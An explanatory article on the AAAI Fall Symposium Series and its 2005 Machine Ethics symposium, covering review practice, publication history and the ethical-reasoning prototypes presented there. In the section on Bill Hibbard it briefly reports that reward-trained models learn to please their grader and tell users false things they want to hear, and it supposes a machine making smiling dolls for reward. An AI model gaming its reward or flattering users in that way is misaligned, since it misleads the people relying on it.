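# The AAAI Fall Symposium Series and its meetings on machine ethics, trust and AI risk

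## What is an AAAI Fall Symposium, and how are its papers published?

The Fall Symposium Series is a yearly set of small research meetings on artificial intelligence, held at the same time in the same hotel. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, sponsors the series and handles the logistics. Each meeting, or symposium, has one topic and its own organisers. The eight symposia in 2005 included ones on AI in eldercare, the semantic web and machine ethics (the study of how to make machines behave ethically).

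AAAI's *2026 Fall Symposium Series* (2026) gives the current rules. A symposium lasts two and a half days and usually has 40 to 75 participants, who each attend only that symposium. The 2026 timetable has about 14 hours of sessions over a Thursday, a Friday and a Saturday morning, with a reception on the first evening and a plenary session on the second. AAAI says the symposia are this long to give participants far more time for feedback and discussion than a one-day workshop allows.

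All speakers must give their talks in person, though people elsewhere can watch a livestream if someone requests one. Everyone has to register, including the organisers. Early registration for 2026 cost $395 for AAAI members, $560 for non-members and $225 for student members.

AAAI's symposia page lists past Fall series back to 1992. It doesn't mark that year's series as the first, so the true start may be earlier. AAAI held five symposia in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in October 1992, then took the series to Raleigh, North Carolina, in 1993 and New Orleans in 1994. dblp's *AAAI Fall Symposium Series*, a page in an online bibliography of computer science, gives Arlington, Virginia, or Washington, D.C., as the location for every year from 2004 to 2022 except 2020 and 2021, when the series was online because of the pandemic. AAAI (2020) had first planned to shorten each symposium to two days,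 to make room for spring meetings that COVID-19 had displaced. The series has been back in Arlington since 2022.

### How a topic gets in

Researchers propose the topics and volunteer to run the meetings. For the 2019 series, AAAI asked for a proposal of two to five pages with a title, a description of the topic, the names of an organising committee (preferably three or more people at different sites) and a list of people who had already said they might come. Proposals were due on 3 May, AAAI promised an answer by 17 May, and the symposia opened on 7 November, so a new topic could go from proposal to meeting in about six months.

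Compiling a list of interested people is part of organizing a symposium. On 24 May 2026, Boerkoel (2026), in *Call for interest*, asked researchers on an automated planning mailing list to fill in a form if they might attend a symposium on planning and climate change. The form was non-binding and was meant to show that the idea had an audience. "Planning for a Better Planet" was later one of the nine symposia for which AAAI accepted papers that autumn.

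AAAI's criteria for symposia have changed little. For the 2018 series, AAAI wanted a topic of interest to some of its members, an expected attendance of around 40, and organisers with technical knowledge, organisational skill and connections to the communities they hoped to attract. It also wanted topics without an established venue, and called those with yearly conferences or workshops "inappropriate". The Spring series has its own call but nearly the same rules. For Spring 2025, AAAI had raised the target size to between 40 and 75 and kept the exclusion.

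Very few people choose which symposia are held. Christopher Geib co-chaired the Fall series when AAAI called for proposals for 2016, and he chaired the standing committee that selected the 2018 and 2019 programmes, with Ron Petrick as co-chair. Geib and Petrick also reviewed all the proposals for Spring 2025.

A symposium meets again only if somebody writes a new proposal and AAAI accepts it. The rule against topics with yearly meetings should make long runs rare, but AAAI seems to apply it loosely, or mainly to meetings held elsewhere. "Unifying Representations for Robot Application Development" was on the Fall programme every year from 2023 to 2026, and the symposium on AI Trustworthiness and Risk Assessment for Challenged Contexts (ATRACC) reached its third year in 2026. The organisers of a symposium on human-robot interaction, in their entry for AAAI's 2022 series, traced their meetings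 back to 2014. Because volunteers propose the symposia, a gap in the record may mean only that nobody had time to organise a meeting that year.

### How much review a paper gets

At a large conference such as AAAI's annual one, reviewers score each paper without knowing who wrote it. The conference rejects most submissions, so researchers treat acceptance as a mark of quality.

Symposium organisers look for participants who have something to discuss, and AAAI encourages them to include speculative work and work in progress alongside finished work. AAAI leaves the reviewing to the organisers, and practice has varied widely even within one year. In 2022 the organisers of the symposium on predictive maintenance promised blind review of papers up to six pages long. A symposium on cognitive theories in AI used single-blind review, in which reviewers know who wrote the paper but authors do not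 know who reviewed it. A symposium on shared university teaching required only a one-page abstract, and one on machines that assess their own abilities accepted short summaries of papers that had already appeared elsewhere.

For the 2024 ATRACC symposium, the organisers chose single-blind review, with a limit of eight pages for full papers and four for posters, short papers and position papers. They promised to put every accepted paper in the proceedings. Authors had to submit by 2 August and heard back two weeks later, on 16 August. hongqinlab's *Tentative AAAI Fall 2024 symposium important dates* (2024), a blog copy of AAAI's timetable for organisers, lists the same two dates for the whole series. The 2026 call for *The 3rd Symposium on AI Trustworthiness and Risk Assessment for Challenged Contexts* (ATRACC) moved the dates to September but kept single-blind review and the two-week interval.

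In two weeks, a reviewer can read an eight-page paper and judge whether it is relevant, clear and free of obvious mistakes, but can rarely rerun an experiment or work through a long proof. Authors also have little time to respond to reviews, as they usually would. Because review is single-blind, reviewers may be more lenient with well-known authors. Organisers also have some reason to be lenient, since they need several dozen participants and many come because they have a paper to present. AAAI Press checks each accepted paper before publication, but only for formatting, metadata and whether the file displays properly.

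A symposium paper can still be right, but acceptance alone is weak evidence for its claims. A reader has to look at the method to see how large the sample was, what the comparison was, and whether the authors tested the system at all. This is easy to forget because a four-page position paper and an eight-page experiment appear in the same volume with the same kind of reference.

Discussion is the main reason for the format, but little of it is recorded. Organisers of the 2024 symposia had until 13 December to submit a report of 400 to 700 words for *AI Magazine*, AAAI's periodical. *Reports of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence's 2025 Fall Symposium Series*, a joint report by Braunschweig, Cornell and colleagues, covers six symposia from the following year. Participants' objections, and the ideas they dropped as a result, are mostly recorded only if an author revised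 a paper to reflect them.

### Where the papers went

For many years AAAI published each symposium's papers as a separate technical report. Each report's number is made up of the season, the year and the symposium's number, so FS-05-06 is the report of the sixth symposium of Fall 2005, Machine Ethics. dblp lists separate numbered reports up to 2012. From 2013 to 2017 it has a single AAAI Press entry for each year's symposia, although AAAI still asked organisers to collect papers for "technical reports" in its 2016 call.

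In its call for proposals for the Fall 2018 series, AAAI told prospective organisers that it "will no longer be producing symposium technical reports" and that they were free to publish elsewhere. AAAI therefore published no volumes for the five Fall series from 2018 to 2022, and whether and where a paper appeared depended on the symposium's organisers.

Some organisers used CEUR Workshop Proceedings, a free online series for workshop papers. dblp has one such volume for each of the five years:

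| Fall series | Topic of the CEUR volume |
|---|---|
| 2018 | Adversary-aware learning in cybersecurity |
| 2019 | Cognitive systems for anticipatory thinking (short papers) |
| 2020 | AI for social good |
| 2021 | Human partnership with medical AI |
| 2022 | "Thinking fast and slow" and other cognitive theories in AI |

One volume a year is a small share of a series meant to include about eight symposia annually. The real number may be higher, because the index has gaps. For 2005, it lists three reports but not Machine Ethics. In 2022, the organisers of two other symposia, on climate and on knowledge-guided machine learning, offered authors the option of an open-access proceedings site. The group behind the 2022 CEUR volume had at first announced only that it would publish a collection of selected work after the meeting.

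Some symposia published nothing. The blog post *AAAI Spring Symposia Return to their Roots* (2024) describes what happened in the Spring series after AAAI stopped publishing its papers in 2019. Some organisers never produced proceedings, and their authors had not known this in advance. The change also made it harder for some researchers to attend, because many universities pay for travel only when a conference leads to a publication. The post is one commentator's account and gives no figures, but the Fall series worked under the same arrangement and probably had the same problems. Anyone counting Fall Symposium papers on a subject over time should expect an artificial dip in these years.

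AAAI resumed publishing the papers itself in 2023, in a new serial, the *Proceedings of the AAAI Symposium Series*. According to AAAI's archive, volume 1 contains the papers of the first Summer Symposium Series, held in Singapore that July, and volume 2 contains those of the Fall 2023 series. The Fall 2024 papers are in volume 4 and the Fall 2025 papers in volume 7. AAAI describes the symposia as "previously published as AAAI Technical Reports", which is true but omits the five years between the technical reports and the new serial.

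The new arrangement is more dependable for authors, but publication is not automatic. In 2024 organisers who wanted their symposium in the proceedings had to take submissions through AAAI's site and meet its deadlines for decisions and final versions. Each published paper gets a DOI, a permanent identifier that makes it easy to find and cite. Publication is also quick; papers from the meeting of 6–8 November 2025 went online on 23 November.

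### Machine ethics, trust and risk

Three of the nine symposia in the 2026 proceedings system have "trustworthy" or "trustworthiness" in their titles, and a fourth is about aligning AI systems with human values. People use these words loosely, and some disagreements in the field arise because researchers mean different things by them.

Machine ethics concerns how machines should behave, rather than how people should use computers. One question in the field is how a driverless taxi should act when braking hard would protect a pedestrian but might injure its passenger. Whether a city should license such taxis falls outside the field because it concerns the city's conduct.

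Trust is a person's willingness to rely on a system, and trustworthiness is the set of properties, such as reliability and robustness, that justify relying on it. Either can exist without the other. The ATRACC organisers also distinguish both from performance, and in 2024 and 2026 they invited papers on how the three are related.

A paper in the Fall 2025 proceedings, *Designing Safety Specifications for Clinical AI* (Ahmed, 2025), shows how trust in a model can be misplaced. Ahmed tested simple models that predict how long a patient will stay in hospital. Such a model can give a single figure, such as five days, and a range that should contain the true length of stay with a chosen probability. On data from several hospitals, the single figures had an acceptable average error, but the ranges contained the true length of stay far less often than they should have. The average error does not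 reveal this problem, so a bed manager who was reassured by it might plan the ward around unreliable ranges.

Risk assessment means estimating how likely a system is to fail and how much harm the failure would do. For the bed manager, that would mean finding out how often a patient's stay falls outside the predicted range and what happens when it does, such as an empty bed or a cancelled operation. Both estimates are needed because a hospital might accept an error rate in bed planning that would be intolerable in a program that sets drug doses. The ATRACC organisers argued in their 2025 call for papers that the rapid adoption of AI in critical systems brings new kinds of error, which raise the level of risk and so limit how trustworthy the systems can be.

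## What did the 2005 Machine Ethics symposium propose?

The Machine Ethics symposium met in Arlington, Virginia, from 4 to 6 November 2005. Its chairs were Michael Anderson, a computer scientist at the University of Hartford; Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher at the University of Connecticut; and Chris Armen, a computer scientist at Amherst College. The contents list of the technical report, FS-05-06, includes 19 papers and a preface (AAAI, 2005).

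The chairs thought that people would have less to fear from autonomous machines if the machines could take ethics into account. They also hoped the work would improve ethics itself, since a programmer has to spell out details that a philosopher can leave vague. Some papers described prototypes and others presented plans or arguments, so they differ a lot in how much can be tested.

### What would make a machine ethical?

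James Moor, a philosopher at Dartmouth College, offered a classification of ethical agents that the Andersons soon adopted. *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics* (Moor, 2007) describes four kinds. An ethical impact agent is anything whose actions help or harm people, whether or not anyone intended that. Moor's example is a computerised watch that helps its owner get to appointments on time. An implicit ethical agent has safety or security built into its design, like a cash machine that pays out the right amount and limits daily withdrawals. An explicit ethical agent works out what to do from general principles and adjusts them to the case. Moor knew of no real example, and pointed to the robots in Isaac Asimov's stories, which consult three laws before they act. A full ethical agent also has consciousness, intentions and free will, like a normal adult human. At the 2005 meeting,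 Moor also included a category for autonomous agents, which he soon dropped.

Moor advised researchers to aim for explicit agents. He thought implicit agents were too modest a goal, and he saw no need to settle whether a machine could be conscious. A chess program plays well without consciousness because it has good information about the game and processes it well, and Moor thought the same might be true of ethical decisions. He conceded that implicit and explicit agents may differ only in degree, which makes it hard to say when a program qualifies as explicit. Susan Anderson suggested in *Asimov’s “Three Laws of Robotics” and Machine Metaethics* that a practical sign is whether the machine can judge a dilemma that nobody has presented to it before, which a cash machine can't do.

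Anderson wanted researchers to build an ethical adviser first and an autonomous ethical machine later. She argued that an adviser would be a smaller job, because it can serve one group of people in a few kinds of situation. The public would probably accept it more readily, because people would still make the decisions. It can also ask its user for facts that a machine would struggle to gather alone. Where ethicists disagree, it can leave the decision to the user, whereas an autonomous machine would have to do nothing or choose arbitrarily. Bruce McLaren, another of the symposium's authors, had already built an adviser that only pointed out the ethical features of a dilemma and left the verdict to the user.

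Anderson's main reason concerned moral status, meaning whether a being's interests count. A machine that acts on ethical principles needs a rule for whether to count itself among those affected. An adviser doesn't, because it takes no part in the situation. This argument is weaker than it looks, since an adviser also needs a list of whose interests count. Anderson's answer was that an adviser can follow accepted moral theory and count only humans. A designer could make the same assumption for an autonomous machine, but it would matter more there, because if the machine did have interests, it would give them up every time it acted.

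Anderson discussed Asimov's story "The Bicentennial Man", in which bullies order a robot called Andrew to take itself apart. Asimov's laws require Andrew to obey humans and forbid it to hurt them, so it can neither refuse nor fight back. Anderson argued that a robot with Andrew's abilities meets most, if not all, of the conditions that philosophers have proposed for having rights, so the laws would be immoral. Steve Torrance, by contrast, argued that only organic beings really feel anything, so only they can be full ethical agents.

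### Adding up pleasure and weighing duties

Anderson, Anderson and Armen presented two prototypes. The first, Jeremy, shares its name with Jeremy Bentham, the philosopher who described utilitarian reasoning as "moral arithmetic". It applies act utilitarianism, the theory that the right action is the one with the best total consequences for everyone affected, and it counts only pleasure and displeasure as consequences. The calculation for each possible action is:

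total net pleasure = the sum, over everyone affected, of intensity × duration × probability

Intensity runs from 2 (very pleasurable) to −2 (very displeasurable). The action with the highest total is the right one, and if two actions tie, both are right.

Suppose Ana has promised to take her mother to lunch, and a friend then asks for help moving house the same day. The numbers below are invented, and duration is in days.

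| Person | Keep the lunch date | Help the friend |
|---|---|---|
| Mother | 2 × 1 × 0.8 = 1.6 | −1 × 1 × 0.8 = −0.8 |
| Friend | −1 × 2 × 0.5 = −1.0 | 2 × 2 × 0.8 = 3.2 |
| Ana | 1 × 1 × 0.8 = 0.8 | −1 × 1 × 0.5 = −0.5 |
| Total | 1.4 | 1.9 |

On these figures Ana should help her friend. But if the friend's feelings last one day instead of two, the totals become 1.9 and 0.3, and Ana should go to lunch. Few people could confidently estimate how long such feelings will last. *An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) describes a version of Jeremy that requires less input. It leaves out duration and offers five levels of pleasure and three of likelihood, which it converts to 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2. This makes the form easier to fill in but doesn't make the user's guesses more accurate.

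The team argued that an ideal version of such a program could follow the theory at least as well as a person, because it would calculate strictly, be impartial and consider every possible action. The claim about calculation is plausible. But Jeremy's calculations include only the people and actions that its user enters, so a user who leaves somebody out will get a biased answer.

The three researchers did not think act utilitarianism itself was good enough. It can approve of killing one person to save five, which most ethicists reject. It also gives Ana's promise no weight beyond her mother's disappointment.

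Their second program starts from prima facie duties, which bind unless a stronger duty overrides them. The philosopher W. D. Ross listed seven: to keep promises, make amends, return favours, treat people as they deserve, do good, avoid harm and improve oneself. Under this approach, Ana's promise counts in its own right. Ross gave no procedure for resolving conflicts between duties other than using one's intuition. Anderson and colleagues objected that people could then justify whatever they felt like doing by declaring that the duty supporting it was the most important.

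One way to settle conflicts between duties is to give each duty a numerical weight, multiply it by how far an action satisfies or violates the duty, and add up the results. Susan Anderson proposed learning the decision procedure from ethicists by generalising from their intuitions about particular cases. For a weighted program, that would mean adjusting the weights until the program agrees with the ethicists on a set of training cases. The program would then learn any prejudice the ethicists share, and would have no agreed answer to learn from where they disagree.

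By 2006 the team had also concluded that fixed weights were too crude. In an invented example, a patient refuses treatment. An informed refusal scores 2 and a refusal out of fear scores 1, while severe harm from going untreated scores 2 and slight harm scores 1. Suppose ethicists say that a doctor should accept an informed refusal even if severe harm will follow, but should question a fearful one even if only slight harm is at stake. The first verdict requires a larger weight for respecting the patient's choice than for preventing harm, and the second requires a smaller one, so no pair of weights can produce both. The team's medical adviser program, MedEthEx, learned logical rules instead.

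### Proving that an action is permitted

Konstantine Arkoudas, Selmer Bringsjord and Paul Bello, of Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, wanted more certainty than a weighted sum can give. They proposed using machine-checked proofs to establish that a robot's action is permitted or obligatory. The proofs would be in a deontic logic, a formal logic of what is obligatory, permitted and forbidden. The researchers took a logic the philosopher John Horty had devised for reasoning about what agents ought to do, encoded its rules of inference in a proof system called Athena, and gave an example proof.

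A follow-up paper, *Toward a General Logicist Methodology for Engineering Ethically Correct Robots* (Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello, 2006), describes the general method. People first choose an ethical code, such as a utilitarian code, a Kantian one or a hospital's own rules, and translate it into formulas. They add general truths about, for example, the order of events in time, and facts about the robot's surroundings, such as the hospital's floor plan. Software then looks for a proof that a proposed action is permitted. If the logic can't settle the question, a person steps in. The researchers chose a style of proof that resembles ordinary human argument so that this person could follow it, and they wanted the system to explain its proofs in English.

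A hospital code might forbid withholding pain relief in certain circumstances. If the formulas state that those circumstances hold for a particular patient, the software can derive that withholding the drug is forbidden, and the robot won't withhold it. Bringsjord and colleagues also required robots to carry out their obligations, as far as conflicts between actions allow. Otherwise a robot might satisfy its code by doing nothing, which could kill a patient in intensive care.

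Bringsjord and colleagues preferred proof to testing because a robot can pass every trial and still fail with the next patient, whereas a valid proof covers every case that fits its premises. But the premises also have to be true. If a sensor wrongly indicates that a patient is comfortable, the patient will still be in pain even if the proof is valid. Engineers would therefore still need to test the sensors and the translation of the code. Bringsjord and colleagues also expected that machines would be unable to work directly with rules written in English for the foreseeable future. Language models can now do so, which should make the translation easier, but a model's reading of a rule lacks the guarantee that Bringsjord's group wanted.

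Thomas Powers examined a different kind of rule-based machine, founded on Immanuel Kant's ethics. Kant held that you may act on a maxim, the personal rule behind an action, only if you could will that everyone act on it. On one reading, this means checking the maxim for contradictions, a task computers are good at. The machine would restate the maxim as a rule for everyone, check whether the result is consistent, and classify the action as forbidden, permitted or obligatory.

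Powers saw that such a check might forbid almost nothing. Kant's example is a man who borrows money with a false promise to repay it. The rule "make a false promise when you need money" does not contradict itself. A contradiction appears only when we add that nobody would believe these promises if everyone made them, and the machine needs some way to get that fact. Powers considered adding further maxims and supporting rules. Without them, the machine would forbid only maxims that plainly contradict themselves, so it could allow a cruel maxim that is consistent.

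In *Prospects for a Kantian Machine*, Powers (2006) also worried about exceptions. In ordinary deductive logic, a new fact never cancels a conclusion, but in moral reasoning it often seems to. For example, you ought to keep an appointment, but not if you notice a child drowning on the way. Logicians call this kind of inference nonmonotonic, and it is harder to automate. Powers considered versions of the Kantian test that use commonsense reasoning of this sort, or that treat ethical deliberation as something like revising one's beliefs.

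### Learning ethics from examples

Wendell Wallach, Colin Allen and Iva Smit divided the possible designs into top-down and bottom-up. A top-down designer starts from an ethical theory and imposes it on the machine. A bottom-up designer builds a system to reach some goal or standard, which need not be stated in theoretical terms. Jeremy, the deontic logic and the Kantian machine are all top-down, and so is the Utilibot, a utilitarian mobile robot that Christopher Cloos proposed at the same meeting. A duty program with learned weights is a mixture, because its duties come from Ross and its weights from cases.

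Marcello Guarini took a bottom-up approach using neural networks, programs that learn patterns from examples. Wallach (2007), in *Artificial Moral Agents (AMAs)*, describes how he trained a network on 22 short cases. Guarini labelled it permissible for Jack to kill Jill when this saves innocent lives, but impermissible when Jack makes a lot of money from it. He then tested the network on 38 more cases, which it classified fairly well.

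Sixty cases are very few, and if they were all as simple as these, the network needed to find only a simple pattern. It could also find the wrong pattern, and Wallach noted that it might become biased towards one sex unless Jack and Jill did exactly the same things in the training cases. The labels are also open to dispute. They mark killing to save lives as permissible, which is odd because the Andersons rejected utilitarianism for allowing much the same thing. However, the cases are too short to show whether Jill was, for example, an attacker.

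Guarini was interested in particularism, a family of views that play down the role of general principles in moral judgement. A network that sorts cases without any stated principle seems to support such views. But this network couldn't give reasons for its answers or derive a principle from them, and Guarini thought a better artificial moral agent would have to. He concluded that particularists may underestimate some kinds of principle, which people seem to need when they revise their moral beliefs.

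Rzepka and Araki (2005), in *What Statistics Could Do for Ethics?*, proposed drawing on the views of the public instead of ethicists. They were developing programs that search Japanese web pages for what people usually do, what tends to happen next and how people feel about it. They hoped that a household robot could use the results as a "safety valve" to avoid actions that most people find bad or strange. The results would depend on context. Their searches found that most Japanese people like beer, but not warm beer, and running away is neutral in itself but bad as part of a robbery.

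To measure feelings about something, Rzepka and Araki compared how often people wrote that they liked or loved it with how often they wrote that they disliked or hated it, multiplying the counts for "loved" and "hated" by 1.3. With invented counts of 100 for "liked", 50 for "loved", 40 for "disliked" and 10 for "hated", the score should be 165 divided by 53, or about 3.1. The printed formula inverts this ratio and gives 0.32, so popular things would get low scores.

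Rzepka and Araki planned to simulate a robot in a small flat and see how it handled a fire or an intruder, but their paper has no results from an ethical test. They argued that most people behave ethically without studying ethics, just as they speak without studying grammar, and that copying millions of people might be safer than obeying rules from a few. They accepted that the majority can be wrong but thought such errors harmless, such as not knowing the latest measurement of Mount Everest. This is too optimistic, because many societies have accepted slavery, and a robot that had learned from their writings would probably have accepted it too.

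### Bill Hibbard's objection

Bill Hibbard, of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, also submitted a paper. The organisers rejected it but invited him to present a poster and a short abstract. In an online note, *Rebuttal to Reviews for 2005 AAAI Symposium on Machine Ethics*, he blamed a "poor reviewing process" and criticised the technical report. He wrote that all the papers on implementation except Guarini's used logic. He thought the symposium should have considered reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards which actions to repeat. He also complained that there was no serious discussion of how intelligent machines would affect society.

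Hibbard had an obvious reason to be annoyed, so his claim about logic needs checking against the papers. It fits the papers by Powers and by Arkoudas, Bringsjord and Bello, but not the one by Rzepka and Araki, who counted words on web pages, or Jeremy, which adds up pleasure. Perhaps Hibbard meant any ethics that a designer writes out explicitly. That would cover Jeremy but not the web statistics, so the claim was too strong. His claim about reinforcement learning was better supported, since none of these prototypes learned from rewards. Rzepka and Araki came closest. They assumed that people do everything in order to feel good, and wanted their robot to act when its user's feelings turned negative.

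Hibbard thought that an intelligent mind first learns a model of the world from experience and uses it to trace which actions led to which rewards, and that logic develops later as part of that model. He wanted to put ethics into a machine's rewards because what the machine learns may override ethics written as logical rules. Hibbard's rejected paper, *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines* (2005), proposed that machines should value people's long-term satisfaction with life and try hardest to help the least happy.

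Critics had already objected online that such a machine might make huge numbers of smiling dolls. Hibbard replied that a superintelligent machine would recognise human happiness better than humans do. That answers only part of the objection, because a machine might recognise that a doll isn't happy and still make dolls if dolls earned the reward.

Hibbard was right that reward deserved attention, since AI companies now train their leading models with reinforcement learning. But this training can also teach a model to please its grader. For example, models trained on human ratings tend to tell users what they want to hear, even when it is false.

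The rest of Hibbard's paper was about politics. He expected machines eventually to do every job better and more cheaply than people, leaving everyone unemployed in a society that could afford to make everyone wealthy. He feared that a small elite would use the machines to rule. He proposed a broad public movement to regulate the design of intelligent machines, along with international treaties and public research money to help regulated projects outcompete illegal ones. He said the organisers had rejected at least one other paper on such practical questions. Bringsjord's paper discussed the technologist Bill Joy's warnings about intelligent machines, but Hibbard complained that it did so only to rebut them.

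The organisers could reply that machine ethics concerns how machines should behave, while unemployment depends on how people use them. This distinction works for a cash machine, but less well for the machines Hibbard had in mind. Those would be powerful enough to determine how a society shares its wealth, so whoever chose their values would be making a political decision for everyone else.

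## What followed the 2005 meeting, and how did the series turn to trust?

Several of the 2005 papers led to articles in the July 2006 special issue of the magazine *IEEE Intelligent Systems*, which was on machine ethics. Bringsjord's group developed its logical machines there, and Powers developed his Kantian ones. In 2011 the Andersons edited a book, *Machine Ethics*, for Cambridge University Press. Guarini wrote a chapter on neural networks and moral principles, and the Andersons described a broader version of their method, in which a program learns the duties themselves from a dialogue with ethicists.

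The special issue also linked machine ethics to trust. In *Why Machine Ethics?*, Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006) pointed out that hundreds of engineers may work on one machine, so perhaps none of them can predict what it will do in a new situation. They argued that people can trust a machine that works out of its designers' sight only if they are confident that its behaviour meets appropriate norms. They therefore wanted to build ethical decision-making into the machine, and set aside whether it could ever be a genuine moral agent.

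### Learning a rule from four patients

The most complete result in the special issue was MedEthEx, the Andersons' program for advising health workers. Anderson and colleagues had first presented it in 2005, at a Fall symposium on AI in eldercare that ran alongside the Machine Ethics symposium. It deals with a single dilemma, whether a health worker should accept a competent adult's refusal of a recommended treatment or try again to change the patient's mind.

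The duties that matter here are to avoid harm, do good and respect the patient's autonomy. A refusal is fully autonomous if the patient understands the situation and is free enough from outside pressures, such as lack of money, and from inner ones, such as pain or irrational fear. Going untreated may cause no harm, some harm or severe harm, and treatment might bring no improvement in quality of life, some improvement or a great one. Since a refusal is either fully autonomous or not, there are 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 possible cases.

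The team trained the program on four of them:

1. A patient refuses an antibiotic because of long-standing religious beliefs and will probably die. The doctor should accept.
2. A patient believes a false rumour that a medicine is unsafe. It would only have eased some symptoms of a virus. The doctor should accept.
3. A patient with incurable cancer has convinced himself that he doesn't have it, and refuses chemotherapy that would give him a few more months. The doctor should try again.
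4. A patient refuses simple surgery to remove a large growth from his face. The doctor thinks he is depressed and that the operation would transform his life. The doctor should try again.

The verdicts came from the team's own ethicist and from a book by two philosophers, Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock. For each duty, the team scored both actions from −2 to 2 and took the difference. In the antibiotic case, accepting scores −2 for avoiding harm, −2 for doing good and 2 for autonomy, while trying again scores 2, 2 and −1. Subtracting the scores for trying again from those for accepting gives −4, −4 and 3.

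A technique called inductive logic programming then searched for conditions that fitted all four verdicts and none of their opposites. Let H, B and A be the differences for avoiding harm, doing good and autonomy. The program concluded that one action is better than another if at least one of these lines is true:

- A ≥ 3
- H ≥ −1, B ≥ −3 and A ≥ −1
- H ≥ 1 and A ≥ −2
- B ≥ 3 and A ≥ −2

Under this rule, a health worker should always accept a fully autonomous refusal. If the refusal is not fully autonomous, the health worker should try again when going untreated would cause any harm or deprive the patient of a great benefit. The table shows the result for the nine cases in which the refusal is not fully autonomous.

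| Harm from going untreated | No benefit lost | Some benefit lost | Great benefit lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Accept | Accept (patient 2) | Try again (patient 4) |
| Some | Try again | Try again (patient 3) | Try again |
| Severe | Try again | Try again | Try again |

The program could cover 18 cases after seeing four mostly because of which four were chosen. If a doctor should accept an autonomous refusal that will lead to death, she should surely accept one that will do less damage, so the answer to the antibiotic case also settles eight others. By the same reasoning, the answers for the other three patients settle four more. The program had to go further in only two cases, where a refusal that isn't fully autonomous would cause mild or severe harm but lose the patient no benefit.

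Anderson and colleagues thought the rule supported Ross's view that avoiding harm is a stronger duty than doing good, because any harm justifies trying again, while a loss of benefit must be great to justify it. Yet a rule that treats the two duties equally fits the same four patients. It gives 1 point for some harm or some lost benefit and 2 points for severe harm or a great lost benefit, and the answer is "try again" if a refusal that isn't fully autonomous scores at least 2. This rule agrees with MedEthEx in 17 of the 18 cases. The exception is one of the two cases above, in which going untreated would cause some harm and no loss of benefit. MedEthEx's answer there was "try again" because its search favoured rules with few conditions. The team counted that answer as correct, and ethicists may well agree, but it didn't follow from the training cases.

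MedEthEx shows that a program can turn verdicts about a narrow dilemma into a rule that people can read and dispute. If an ethicist finds a case where the rule goes wrong, the team can add the case and have the program revise the rule. The team reported no trial with health workers and no check by ethicists outside the project, so their work doesn't show that the rule works in a hospital. Someone also has to make the hardest judgement before the rule can be applied. If the doctor decided that the man with the facial growth was resigned but not depressed, she might score his refusal as fully autonomous, and the advice would change from "try again" to "accept".

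### Should a machine learn from ethicists' intuitions?

In the 2011 book, the Andersons defended their use of ethicists. They believed that people who have thought long and deeply about ethics gain expertise, and that ordinary people are probably not the best judges of a dilemma. They trained their programs only on cases where ethicists agreed. Ross had made a similar argument in 1930, when he compared the moral convictions of thoughtful people to the observations on which a science depends.

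Hooker and Kim (2018), in *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, rejected this approach. They argued that an intuition is not an argument, that intuitions conflict, and that morally irrelevant details of a situation can change them. They added that professional ethicists' intuitions do not differ significantly from anyone else's. Their evidence for this last claim is indirect, as they admitted in a footnote. The research they cited compares ethicists' beliefs with their behaviour, and an ethicist who eats meat while believing it wrong may still be a good judge of whether it is wrong.

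Hooker and Kim had a stronger objection about disagreement. The Andersons held that a machine should not decide cases on which ethicists are divided. Hooker and Kim replied that a machine may have to act anyway, since doing nothing is also a choice. This problem is serious for a driverless car but minor for an adviser like MedEthEx.

Hooker and Kim also argued that the Andersons' scores cannot protect autonomy. Suppose a company could please 10,000 shareholders by giving false evidence that sends an innocent manager to prison. If each shareholder's gain counts as 1, the violation of the manager's autonomy would have to count as −10,001 to prevent this, but with one shareholder −2 would be enough. This would be a good objection to a program that adds up scores, but MedEthEx doesn't, and its first condition lets a large enough difference in autonomy outweigh any benefit. A related weakness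 is that its scale stops at 2, so it can't distinguish a great benefit to one person from a great benefit to thousands.

Hooker and Kim's alternative resembles Powers's Kantian machine. They start from the idea that people act for reasons, so every action has the form "if these reasons apply, do this". An action is ethical only if the agent can rationally believe that the reasons would still apply if everyone who had them acted the same way. For an agent *a* with reasons *C* and action *A*, they write this as:

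◇P(C(a) ∧ A(a) ∧ ∀x(C(x) ⇒ A(x)))

P means "it is physically possible that", and ◇ means "it is not irrational to believe that". A man who steals a watch because he wants one and can get away with it fails the test, because if everyone in his position did the same, the shop would lock up its watches and he could no longer get away with it.

One way to cheat is to describe the reasons too narrowly. An ambulance driver might use his siren to reach a meeting with his boss and say that this happens too rarely for the city to crack down. Hooker and Kim would answer that his real reason is the more general one that he is late for something important. Somebody therefore has to work out the real reasons and what would happen if everyone acted on them. Hooker and Kim left both jobs to the programmer, so they replaced ethicists' intuitions with a programmer's judgements about facts and reasons.

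Hooker and Kim applied a second principle, respect for autonomy, to one of the Andersons' examples. A patient doesn't want to take a medicine that would make him slightly more comfortable, and a machine must decide whether to tell a supervisor. The Andersons said it should not, because that would violate the patient's autonomy. Hooker and Kim disagreed. On their account, a machine violates autonomy only if it interferes with something the patient plans to do, and a wish for secrecy is not a plan. Their definition is clear but narrow. Under it, a machine that told a neighbour about the patient's illness might not violate his autonomy either, so some other principle would have to explain why that was wrong.

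### Was the symposium ever repeated?

Machine Ethics doesn't seem to have met again in the Fall series. None of the technical reports that dblp lists for 2006 to 2012 has ethics or trust in its title. The closest in subject is from a 2007 symposium on AI and consciousness, since Moor considered consciousness necessary for a full ethical agent. dblp's list is incomplete, though. It omits a 2008 symposium on education informatics that AAAI names, and it doesn't list the symposia separately for 2013 to 2017. AAAI's programmes for 2022 and 2023 had seven symposia each, and none was called Machine Ethics.

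By 2018 researchers could also meet at the AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society, where Hooker and Kim's paper appeared. AAAI's rules for symposia discourage topics that already have a yearly conference. That can't explain why there was no second meeting before 2018; perhaps nobody proposed one. The Spring series also took up the subject in March 2022, with one symposium on measuring how well AI systems reason about ethics and another on assured trust in teams of people and machines.

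### From principles to reliance

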